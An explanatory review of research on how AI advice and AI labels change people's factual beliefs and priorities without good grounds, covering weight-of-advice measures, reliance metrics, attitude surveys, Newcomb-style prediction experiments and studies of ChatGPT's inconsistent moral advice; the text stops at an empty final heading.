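# How AI output changes what people believe or prioritise in decisions without good grounds

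## What it means for AI output to change a belief without good grounds

People now make many decisions using the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. That output can change what they believe is true and how much they care about different considerations. For example, a driver hears a rattle in her car and thinks it is probably harmless. She describes it to a chatbot, which mentions a failing timing chain, and she books a garage because she now thinks an expensive fault is likely. Her *factual belief* has changed. A man choosing between two flats has always put low rent first. He asks an AI assistant to compare them, and the comparison opens with commuting time and returns to it in every paragraph. He already knew both commuting times, so he learns nothing about either flat, yet he picks the more expensive one with the shorter commute. His *priority*, the weight he gives to one consideration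 against others, has changed.

Either change might be a good one. The chatbot's answers about car noises may nearly always be right, and the man may for years have given too little weight to spending an hour on the bus. *Spurious influence* covers only changes in a belief or priority that AI output causes but the information in that output does not justify. The new belief may still be true, just as someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin may happen to be right.

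### The benchmark from Bayes' rule

For factual beliefs, probability theory supplies a standard of justified change. Suppose a person gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time, for true claims and false ones alike. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true and the adviser affirms 24 of them. The other 70 are false, and the adviser wrongly affirms 14. That makes 38 affirmed claims, of which 24 are true. Bayes' rule puts the same count into a formula:

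chance of truth after "yes" = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

So the person should move from 30% to about 63%. If the adviser answers at random, it answers "yes" to 15 of the true claims and 35 of the false ones. Of those 50 claims, 30% are true, so the belief should stay at 30%. AI output that carries no evidence about the question is *uninformative output*, and any change it causes in a factual belief is spurious.

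The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to what the person already knows. If both have read the same mistaken web page, the adviser's agreement is worth much less than 33 percentage points. The calculation also treats the adviser's record as the only reason to believe the answer, but sometimes the answer itself contains a better reason. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI system that judges whether a maze has a way out and draws the route. Anyone can trace the route, and if it reaches the exit, the system's record no longer matters. Most explanations in the studies they reviewed, such as highlighted words in a film review, did not allow this kind of check.

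### Weight of advice

Many judgments are quantities, and for these psychologists have a simpler measure. In a judge-advisor experiment a participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

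*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam to illustrate how to measure the weight a person gives to advice. A participant who first guesses 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

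*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that experiments typically find a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, which means people lean towards their own first answer. The rational weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the participant. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* puts it at roughly 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and it changes as the gap in accuracy widens. A weight of 0.3 would be too low for a good weather forecaster's advice and too high for an answer chosen by rolling dice.

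People adjust how closely they follow advice to what they hear about the adviser, but not by much. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These averages can hide differences between people. An average of 50% could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it fully and the other half ignore it.

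### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The adviser in the Bayesian example is wrong one time in five, so a person can move from 30% to 63% on a false claim without making any mistake in reasoning. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading such a person's reliance on advice. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate only if the advice turns out to be correct. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI system to do better than they would alone. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which people are right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time. Under outcome grading, an unsure person who defers to the system on the one occasion when it fails has relied on it inappropriately, which seems absurd. They also describe two loan applications with identical details and identical AI recommendations, where one borrower repays and the other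 defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

The stronger evidence of spurious influence is a change in belief or priorities larger than the system's record and the visible features of the case could support. A bad outcome alone does not prove such influence. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so a photographer who knows this has less excuse for trusting it in a white landscape.

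*Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person could tell. Researchers often ignore what the person could tell because outcomes are easier to count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the cases that such studies count. When a person starts out right and the advice is wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (over-reliance). When she starts out wrong and the advice is right, she can switch (correct AI reliance) or refuse to (incorrect self-reliance). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a cruder measure, the *switch fraction*, which records only how often people change their first answer to match the advice, not whether they should have.

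Even finer measures of reliance can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8% to 66.9% of trials when participants saw advice broken down by type of input, along with explanations. The rate rose because participants followed the system more often, and the system was right on 75% of trials. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. A participant who blindly followed every recommendation would have scored 75% on the same measure.

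*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI recommendation when it differs from her own. It compares her performance with that of an ideal Bayesian who sees the same information. Some of the shortfall comes from following the system too often or too seldom. The rest, called *discrimination loss*, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The paper measures both in lost payoff, because if the person's own judgment and the AI recommendation are equally worthless, every level of reliance gives the same payoff. A belief can therefore change without good grounds and without making the decision worse, and a study that measures only decision quality will miss that change.

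Errors of under-reliance, where people fail to use helpful AI output, need counting too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, while AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Over-reliance still gets more attention. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

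### Three tests

In ordinary life, nobody can observe what a person would have believed without the AI output. Experimenters get around this by showing groups of people different versions of the output and comparing the groups' beliefs.

Researchers can make the AI's output random. The justified change in belief is then zero, and any systematic difference between people who saw one statement and people who saw its opposite is spurious. This is the cleanest test, but participants often think the output comes from a working system, and they may then reason well from a false premise. The influence is still spurious, because the output contained no information. Whether a participant was at fault depends on what she had reason to believe about the system.

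Experimenters can instead make the output wrong or biased, as in studies that give radiologists incorrect suggestions. This measures the harm directly, by counting the right answers that became wrong. It is weaker evidence that participants changed their minds without good grounds, because they may have had good reason to expect sound advice. The evidence is strongest when participants could easily see information that contradicted the output and had the skill to interpret it.

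The remaining test keeps the content the same and changes only the source or the wording. If an identical estimate moves people further under one label than under another, the label caused the difference. A label can be evidence, since a specialist deserves more weight than a novice, so the experimenter still has to check whether it reflects a real difference in reliability. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou gave laypeople four tasks in which the same advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) plotted those data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* and found similar changes of belief under both labels. Presentation may matter more than the label. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, coherent reasoning in an explanation predicted a correct answer, but people relied on surface signals such as quotations.

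### Why priorities are harder to judge

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. A mechanic can find out whether the driver's timing chain is failing, but no expert can tell the man with the two flats how much an hour of his time is worth in rent. Fok and Weld draw on an older distinction from research on groups between *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and *judgmental* tasks, which depend on evaluation or taste and have no such answer. Most measures of reliance apply to intellective tasks. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, which generative AI output often lacks.

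For a private choice, the standard for priorities is the person's own considered values, meaning what she would endorse after reflection if she had the relevant facts and knew how the AI output had shaped her view. For an official, the standard is the stated policy, which anyone can look up. For example, if a university's rules give interviews and grades equal weight, an admissions panel departs from that standard when an AI summary that lists grades first leads it to give grades twice the weight of interviews.

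Neither standard is as firm as Bayes' rule. People often have no settled weights before they are asked to choose, and a policy may not cover the point at issue. AI output can also give someone a good reason to change their priorities. For example, a comparison might remind the man that his mother lives near one of the flats, which he accepts as a reason of his own. But if it just repeats "commute" six times, he has no new reason to give the commute more weight.

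AI output can also change beliefs and priorities together. A judge who sees a *risk score*, an algorithm's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, may come to think rearrest more likely, may give a given likelihood of rearrest more weight against the defendant's liberty, or both. The decision can be the same in each case, so a researcher has to ask for the judge's own probability estimate as well as the decision to tell them apart.

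### Related terms

Several established terms overlap with spurious influence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what the system did not flag. A proofreader who misses an error because the spelling checker left it unmarked shows this bias without having received any advice. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to the number or answer seen first, even if that number or answer is irrelevant. An AI system's figure may anchor someone who has not yet formed a view, but *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own first estimate among the reasons people give advice too little weight.

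*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use algorithmic advice even when it would help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation*, which Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019, is a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. Aversion typically leaves a belief unchanged when it should change, so people fail to rely on useful advice, but this is rarely spurious influence. Appreciation leads to spurious influence when people give an algorithm's advice more extra weight than its real advantage over human judgment justifies.

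### How beliefs move after an opaque recommendation

Most AI advice comes without the figures that Bayes' rule requires. For example, a bank's system may flag a payment as suspicious without giving a probability or an error rate. Kovach and colleagues studied this situation, in which the recipient does not know the process that generates the message (the "DGP", or data-generating process, in their title).

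The experimenters recruited 377 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. Half the people pictured were over 21 and half were under, but the participants did not know this. For each face, participants used a slider to estimate the chance that the person was over 21. A pop-up from an "AI Assistant" then showed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could adjust their estimate. A possible $6 bonus rewarded honest estimates. The recommendations came from a real age-estimation model that was right for 76.3% of the images. The experimenters told about half the participants nothing about the model. They told the rest its overall accuracy, and that it was right for about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under.

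Three patterns appeared in the 60,252 pairs of first and final beliefs.

- Where a recommendation confirmed an extreme belief, people hardly moved. Participants at 90% or above who saw "Over 21" changed their estimate by less than one percentage point on average.
- Where it contradicted an extreme belief, they moved a long way. Participants at 10% or below who saw "Over 21" went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%.
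- Where it contradicted a belief nearer the middle, they moved less. Participants just below 50% rose by about 8 points.

Models based on Bayes' rule predict a different pattern because they multiply the odds of a belief by a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often a message appears when the claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false. For "Over 21" the ratio was 0.825 to 0.300, or 2.75. It would raise a belief of 2.5% to about 7%, but participants reached 32%. It would raise a belief of 45% to about 69%, an increase of 24 points, but participants' beliefs rose by about 8 points. Multiplication barely shifts odds close to zero, so these models predict the smallest changes for beliefs near zero, where the largest changes occurred. Kovach and colleagues fitted a flexible version that allows for people giving too much or too little weight to the recommendation and to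 their own first belief, and it captured 42% of the predictable variation.

A simpler rule, *weighted inertial updating*, captured 91%. Under this rule, a person reads "more likely over 21" as "the chance is at least 50%". If her belief already meets that condition, she leaves it alone. Otherwise, she moves it part of the way to 50%. The rule also accounts for the 78.6% of occasions on which participants did not touch the slider. But the flexible Bayesian model was a better fit for 37.7% of participants than a version of the inertial rule with personal thresholds.

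The experiment cannot establish that the jump from 2.5% to 32% was spurious influence, though it looks like it. Calculating the 7% figure requires assuming that the model's errors were independent of what participants saw in the face, and accepting their first beliefs as reported. Someone who reports 2.5% after a four-second look may be overconfident, in which case a contradicting recommendation is a fair reason to reconsider. Kovach and colleagues point out that without knowing how the recommendations depend on the picture, some version of Bayes' rule can justify almost any change in belief except a move away from complete certainty. The recommendations helped on average, raising the share of beliefs on the correct side of 50% from 61.8% to 66.2%, but participants would have done much better by copying the model every time.

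Information about the model's accuracy made little difference to how people updated. Participants who received no accuracy figures guessed that the model was 67% accurate overall, compared with 68% among those who received them. Participants' own opinions of the model mattered more. Those who thought it more accurate tended to give its recommendations more weight, by about 0.03 for each additional ten percentage points, compared with a mean weight of 0.34. However, the survey came after the task, so participants may have inferred their opinion of the model from how often they had followed it.

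## How much credit people give automated decisions beforehand

In the face-age experiment, people who thought the model was more accurate tended to give its recommendations more weight. People can form such opinions before they see a system at work. For example, a woman who expects computers to be impartial may accept an automated ruling on her insurance claim without asking how the system reached it. If she expects too much, she will give the ruling more weight than it deserves. Giving automated decisions too much credit beforehand is therefore one precondition of spurious influence. Researchers have mostly measured this credit with surveys.

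### The Dutch scenario experiment

Araujo, Helberger, Kruikemeier and de Vreese published a survey experiment in 2020 on automated decision-making, in which an AI system makes decisions that professionals would otherwise make. They asked a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands for their views on automated decisions in society as a whole. Respondents also read scenarios about specific decisions in the media, health care and the courts, made by either an AI system or a human expert. They rated how fair, useful and risky the decisions were.

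Respondents worried about the risks of automation in general and had mixed opinions about its fairness and usefulness, but they often rated the AI system as highly as the human expert, or higher, on the specific decisions. *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020) used the same survey and found that most respondents assumed AI would be fairer than human decision-makers. Respondents' reasons included human emotions, the AI's reliance on data and calculation, and the role of the programmer.

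These contrasting views can be consistent. Someone can fear a justice system run by computers and still expect a computer to set a fairer fine than a tired judge. When people are asked about automation in general, they can think of everything that could go wrong, but when a scenario includes a human expert, they are reminded that people also make bad decisions.

*Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of ten countries, found that older people and those worried about online privacy had a lower opinion of automated decisions. More educated people and those confident that they could protect their own data had a higher opinion.

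The 958 respondents gave 2,874 scenario responses, three each. The researchers removed 818 of these, about 28%, because they failed a *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether a respondent noticed what the experimenters had varied. Removing so many responses can distort a comparison, since people who misread one version of a scenario may differ from those who misread another. When the researchers included the removed responses, the direction and statistical significance of the results stayed largely the same.

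The experiment measured how people perceived decisions, not whether their beliefs changed, so weight of advice cannot be calculated. The favourable ratings may also have been correct, because some AI systems do decide more fairly than some experts. Fairness is also different from accuracy. A lottery is perfectly fair, but nobody should change a belief because of the number it draws. The results therefore support one precondition of spurious influence, that many people are ready to give AI decisions as much credit as an expert's, but provide no evidence of the influence itself. The data are also at least four years older than ChatGPT, since *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World* (Araujo, de Vreese and colleagues, 2018) reported on the same 958 participants in October 2018.

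*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security, measured respondents' general trust in AI and how often they switched their answer in an identification task after seeing AI advice. Switching varied with trust, but not linearly. Respondents switched more often when the researchers described the algorithm as deserving high confidence, but this description had less effect on people with little general trust in AI. Prior attitudes can therefore be associated with actual changes of answer, some of which will be justified because the advice is good.

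### Ten European countries

In July 2019, Araujo and colleagues put similar questions to 6,643 people in ten European countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, respondents rated automated decision-making an average of 4.07 for usefulness and 3.75 for fairness. Their concerns were stronger, averaging 4.76 for risk and 4.80 for the potential for manipulation. The differences between countries were often minimal.

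The survey also measured something close to a factual belief, which was whether respondents thought a human professional or an AI system would decide more accurately. The scale ran from 1 (the human) to 7 (the AI), with 4 meaning no difference. The average was 3.18 for writing news articles and 3.50 for recommending them, so respondents leaned towards journalists. It was 4.06 for deleting social media posts with false information and 4.15 for banning users who often post such information. Judgements also varied by task in a 2018 US experiment reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). People judged algorithms and humans equally fair at scheduling work, but algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees.

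People disagreed widely around these averages. On the question about banning users, the standard deviation was 1.91 points on a seven-point scale, which means many people were far from neutral in one direction or the other. Respondents who trusted institutions such as parliament more also rated AI as more useful and fairer, by about 0.15 points for each extra point of trust. Those who trusted the news media more were less inclined to prefer AI for news tasks. Ratings of usefulness fell only slightly with age, by about 0.2 points over 40 years. Education, which had mattered in the Dutch experiment, was mostly unrelated to general attitudes here.

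Trust in parliament is not evidence that an algorithm is accurate, so this pattern suggests that some of the credit people give AI has little to do with its performance. Araujo and colleagues suggest instead that people who trust institutions may assume that laws and regulators keep AI systems in check, which would be a fair reason for confidence where such laws exist and work. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right, and respondents may have had very different systems in mind when they read "AI".

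People can give automated decisions more credit in some respects and less in others. Respondents who enjoy thinking hard about problems rated AI as more useful and fairer, but also riskier. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found that people familiar with AI also saw more automated decisions in health care as both riskier and fairer.

People can accept a decision without believing that it is right. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Gabi Schaap and colleagues at Radboud University, who found that people readily accept algorithms' decisions when they expect to benefit. For example, a customer can welcome an automated refund whether or not she thinks the system assessed her complaint correctly.

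### When an AI label lowers belief

People's prior opinion of AI can also make them believe its output less. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed Americans real news headlines with photographs, each labelled as the work of a human or an AI reporter. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated half the headlines true and half false. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4. The 3,029 people in the first experiment each saw only one kind of label, while the 1,005 in the second each saw both.

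The AI label lowered the average accuracy rating by 0.076 points in the first experiment and by 0.145 points in the second. The scale spans three points, so these drops are about 2.5% and 5% of its range. Longoni and colleagues call them 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, which makes them sound larger than they are. The drop was very consistent in the first experiment, though, where 41 of the 42 headlines received lower ratings with the AI label.

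The label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made readers more sceptical but no better at spotting falsehoods. The experimenters attached the labels themselves, so the labels carried no information about which headlines were true. The drop in belief was therefore spurious, even if some readers had good reason to think AI reporters less reliable.

Participants' trust differed much more between human and AI reporters than their belief in the headlines did. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in the first experiment rated their trust in human reporters at 3.30 on average and in AI reporters at 2.57. That gap is 18% of the scale's range, about seven times the relative size of the drop in perceived accuracy. People's stated views of AI in general can therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their belief in a particular claim.

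These results fit *algorithm aversion* better than *algorithm appreciation*, but the headlines concerned COVID-19 and the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Longoni and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on readers seeing human reporters as the default. More recent attitudes to health information are mixed. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one respondent said an "AI label makes me trust it less", while others saw no difference in reliability or trusted AI more.

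### A choice changed by a hidden prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people act differently when they think an AI system has predicted what they will do. The system made no recommendation, and participants did not see its prediction before choosing.

The task is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only Box B, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction and left. The player can now take both boxes or only Box B.

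Philosophers disagree about what she should do. According to *causal decision theory*, she should consider only what her choice can cause. It cannot change what is already in Box B, so taking both boxes always leaves her $1,000 richer than taking only Box B. According to *evidential decision theory*, she should also treat her choice as evidence about what the predictor predicted. People who take only Box B nearly always find $1 million, and people who take both nearly always find Box B empty, so she should take only Box B.

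In the experiments, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nothing they did could change the contents of Box B. They said nothing about the system's accuracy. The comparison groups faced the same payoffs, but the researchers told them that a random device had determined the contents. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check.

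A third study used hypothetical situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere. Candidates who then decline another interview give something up, like players who leave Box A behind.

| Study | Participants | Gave up the sure reward: AI prediction | Gave up the sure reward: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
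| Study 1, real money | 200 | 41.0% | 26.0% (random wheel) |
| Study 2, real money, no interaction | 601 in both versions | 45.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Study 2, real money, after interaction | 601 in both versions | 42.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Study 3, hypothetical situations | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% (no prediction), 36.6% (human expert) |

In the interactive AI version of Study 2, participants chatted with a language model, GPT-4.1, before making their choice. It asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck, then claimed to know what they would do next. The chat made no measurable difference, so telling participants that an AI had made a prediction was enough to change their choices. Across the first two studies, this claim multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39.

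Naito and Shirado estimate the cost at between 10.7% and 42.9% of earnings, depending on what the AI predicts, compared with a group in which everyone takes both boxes. But about 18% of people in the random groups also left the dollar, when they had nothing to gain by it, so the AI story accounts for about 25 extra people in every 100 giving up a dollar.

The first two studies cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of being predicted at all, because their comparison groups faced no predictor. In the third study, a human expert's prediction had a larger effect than an AI system's. General attitudes towards AI were not associated with the choice, which is another reason for caution in using attitude surveys to forecast influence. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to take only Box B, which is evidence against the explanation that people chose it because they didn't understand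 the technology.

In a fourth study, 201 people did the task five times and saw the prediction after each round. The supposed AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the rest. In the second group, the share taking only Box B fell over time but was still 30.6% in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% in Study 2's random groups and conclude that the effect persisted despite repeated wrong predictions. The comparison is weak because the fourth study had no random group of its own. The prediction in the second group was also wrong only when a participant took one box, so anyone who always took both never saw a wrong prediction.

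As more of these participants took both boxes, the system's accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the system was only repeating the same prediction. An observer who saw only the record might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people.

### Whether leaving the dollar is a mistake

On the causal view, everyone who took only Box B made a mistake that cost them a dollar. It would have been a mistake even if the AI had been excellent at predicting, because it had already made its prediction.

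On the evidential view, the answer depends on how accurate the player thinks the AI is. If it predicts either choice correctly with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

only Box B: 3*p*

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Taking only Box B is better when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. In Study 2, participants facing the AI expected it, on average, to match their choice about 62% of the time. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so an evidential reasoner with the average belief should have taken both boxes. In Nozick's version, the prize in Box B is so much larger than the sum in Box A that the threshold is just over 50%, and a belief of 62% would justify taking only Box B.

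Some participants will have put the AI's accuracy above two-thirds, and for them the evidential view recommends taking only Box B. But people who took one box and people who took two held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so those beliefs cannot fully explain the choices. Naito and Shirado suggest that those who took one box were also more inclined to treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted. A statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best. Under that model, there was an 82.6% probability that the AI story increased evidential reasoning, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive.

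Some participants' explanations fit neither theory. A few said they took only Box B to outwit the AI, which they expected to predict a cautious choice. But if the AI had predicted the cautious choice of taking both boxes, Box B would be empty and they would earn nothing.

Naito and Shirado do not call leaving the dollar irrational in itself, since evidential reasoning can support it. But that reasoning requires grounds for believing that the AI is accurate, and participants had no track record to go on. The system made no real predictions, so any confidence that it could beat chance was misplaced. Still, the researchers had told participants that an AI had predicted their choice, so participants could reasonably suppose that it did somewhat better than a coin toss. On the evidential view, the influence was most clearly spurious for those who left the dollar because they thought the AI was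 much more accurate than that.

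## Random and contradictory AI statements in moral and threat judgments

Some of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up a dollar because an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice, although they did not know what it had predicted. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told participants what an AI system had supposedly found out about their values, then asked them to decide who should receive a donor kidney.

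The researchers picked each statement at random, and no AI system had assessed anyone, so the statements were uninformative. Priorities rarely have a right answer, but how much weight a patient's children get relative to the years she has left should not depend on a statement chosen at random.

### Choosing between two patients

In each choice, two patients aged 40 needed the same kidney, and whoever went without it would probably die within a year. One patient would live longer after the transplant. The other had more dependents, meaning children under 18 who relied on the patient for at least half of their support. Chan and colleagues summarised each participant's choices in one number:

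%Life = 100 × (choices of the patient with the longer life expectancy) / (all choices)

Someone who picks the patient expected to live longer in 12 of 20 pairs scores 60%. The score depends partly on which pairs the researchers chose, so a score of 50% does not mean that she gives the two considerations equal weight. But everyone in a study saw the same pairs, so if the average scores of randomly formed groups differ by more than chance would explain, the groups weighed the considerations differently.

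In the first study, 91 people made ten choices and then read a statement from "our AI model". The statement said they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. They then made the same ten choices in a new order, and their scores hardly changed. The p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least that large if the statement had no effect, was 0.30 for the life-expectancy statement and 0.54 for the dependents statement.

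Chan and colleagues then changed the design to make an effect more likely. In the second study, 322 people read the statement before they made any kidney choices. To make it believable, the researchers first asked them to rate 14 claims about whether features such as race should affect who gets a kidney. None of the claims mentioned life expectancy or dependents, so an attentive participant had reason to doubt that an AI could tell from her answers how she weighed the two. The new statements compared the two features directly, for example by telling participants they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents. Some participants also had to say immediately whether they agreed. A control group saw no statement.

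The third study, with 369 people, attributed some of the statements to a test by "expert psychologists" instead of an AI.

| Study | Source and content of the statement | %Life | %Life in control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI: life expectancy | 56% | 45% | 0.056 |
| 2 | AI: life expectancy, then asked if they agreed | 56% | 45% | 0.057 |
| 2 | AI: dependents | 40% | 45% | 0.307 |
| 2 | AI: dependents, then asked if they agreed | 49% | 45% | 0.85 |
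| 3 | AI: life expectancy | 45% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 3 | Psychologists: life expectancy | 60% | 40% | below 0.001 |
| 3 | AI: dependents | 42% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 3 | Psychologists: dependents | 42% | 40% | 0.75 |

The evidence that the AI statements influenced choices is weak. In the second study, participants who saw the statement about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient about two more times in 20, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The tests were also one-sided, so they checked only for a shift towards the statement, and testing for a shift in either direction would roughly double the p-value. In the third study the difference fell to 5 percentage points, or one choice in 20, which is no more than the gap between the two studies' control groups, who saw no statement. The statement about dependents had no reliable effect in any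 study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may form an opinion about dependents more easily, since no patient had more than four.

The psychologists' statement about life expectancy is much stronger evidence that a baseless remark about someone's values can change their priorities. It was associated with four extra choices in 20, and its effect differed reliably from that of the same statement from an AI (p = 0.01). Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the word "expert" may explain the difference. No group read a statement from an "expert AI", or from psychologists without the word "expert", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that word from the effect of the source being human or AI.

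People who disagreed with the AI's statement that they cared more about dependents chose the longer-lived patient 81% of the time, compared with 34% among those who agreed. The statement may have pushed those who rejected it toward the opposite choice. But the same pattern could appear even if it influenced nobody, because people who already put life expectancy first would reject the statement and choose the longer-lived patient.

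### Forming a rule first

Chan and colleagues suggest that participants in the first study resisted the statement because they had already formed a rule. In every pair, one patient had a life expectancy of 20 years and no dependents, and the other had four dependents and a life expectancy of between 1 and 19 years. After a few pairs, a participant could decide to choose the patient with dependents whenever that patient would live at least eight more years. She then only had to check one number, and a remark about her values didn't help her do that. Someone who has not yet decided has to work out what matters to her, and she may take the remark as a clue.

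This explanation is plausible but untested. Between the first and second studies, the researchers changed the order, the wording and the pairs of patients, so any of these changes could explain the different results. The second study's results are also too uncertain to show that the new design had any effect. A cleaner test would keep the wording and the pairs the same and vary only whether people make some choices before they read the statement.

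### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

A chatbot can produce a nearly random statement without an experimenter's help. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

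A week later, they showed each participant one of these answers, followed by a version of the *trolley problem*. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

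In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the majority judgment depended on which argument people had read. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the argument to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This alone does not show that anyone was mistaken, because the advice may have changed only a minority of judgments. Better evidence of a mistake comes from the judgments participants thought they would have made without the advice. The researchers had assigned the arguments at random, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in every group, but they still differed in the direction of the advice each group had read. Participants also thought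 other people were more open to influence, estimating that only 67% would have made the same judgment without advice.

The influence had some basis, because ChatGPT's answers contained arguments. A reader who had never thought about whether it is wrong to use a person as a means might have learned something. However, Krügel and colleagues describe the arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep. A change of view also has weak grounds if it depends on which side of a familiar debate someone happens to read.

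The size of the effect is also uncertain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember advice may also be those it influenced most. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could not show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it, or both had changed people's judgments.

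*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) made that comparison in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people thought it right to use the switch and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger. A separate sample of 1,814 people each received advice on one of four questions, again from ChatGPT or a supposed expert. Advice moved judgments in both directions in the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma. People may be easier to influence when they have no firm view, which would fit the idea that a rule formed beforehand protects them. But that does not explain why Krügel and colleagues found such a large effect in the bridge dilemma. The two studies differed in country, arguments and exclusions, and Ikeda kept everyone in the analysis, including people who may not have read the advice.

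Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, only 21.6% chose the man, but more did so when ChatGPT or an expert recommended him. Because this advice favoured the less experienced surgeon, following it is harder to defend than changing one's mind about a trolley problem.

In Ikeda's study, a general fear of making wrong decisions predicted who changed their answer, and trust in AI did not. But Ikeda counted a change when someone's answer differed from what they said they would have chosen without advice. If people underestimate how much advice influences them, as Krügel and colleagues found, this measure will miss many changes.

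### Advice with and without reasons

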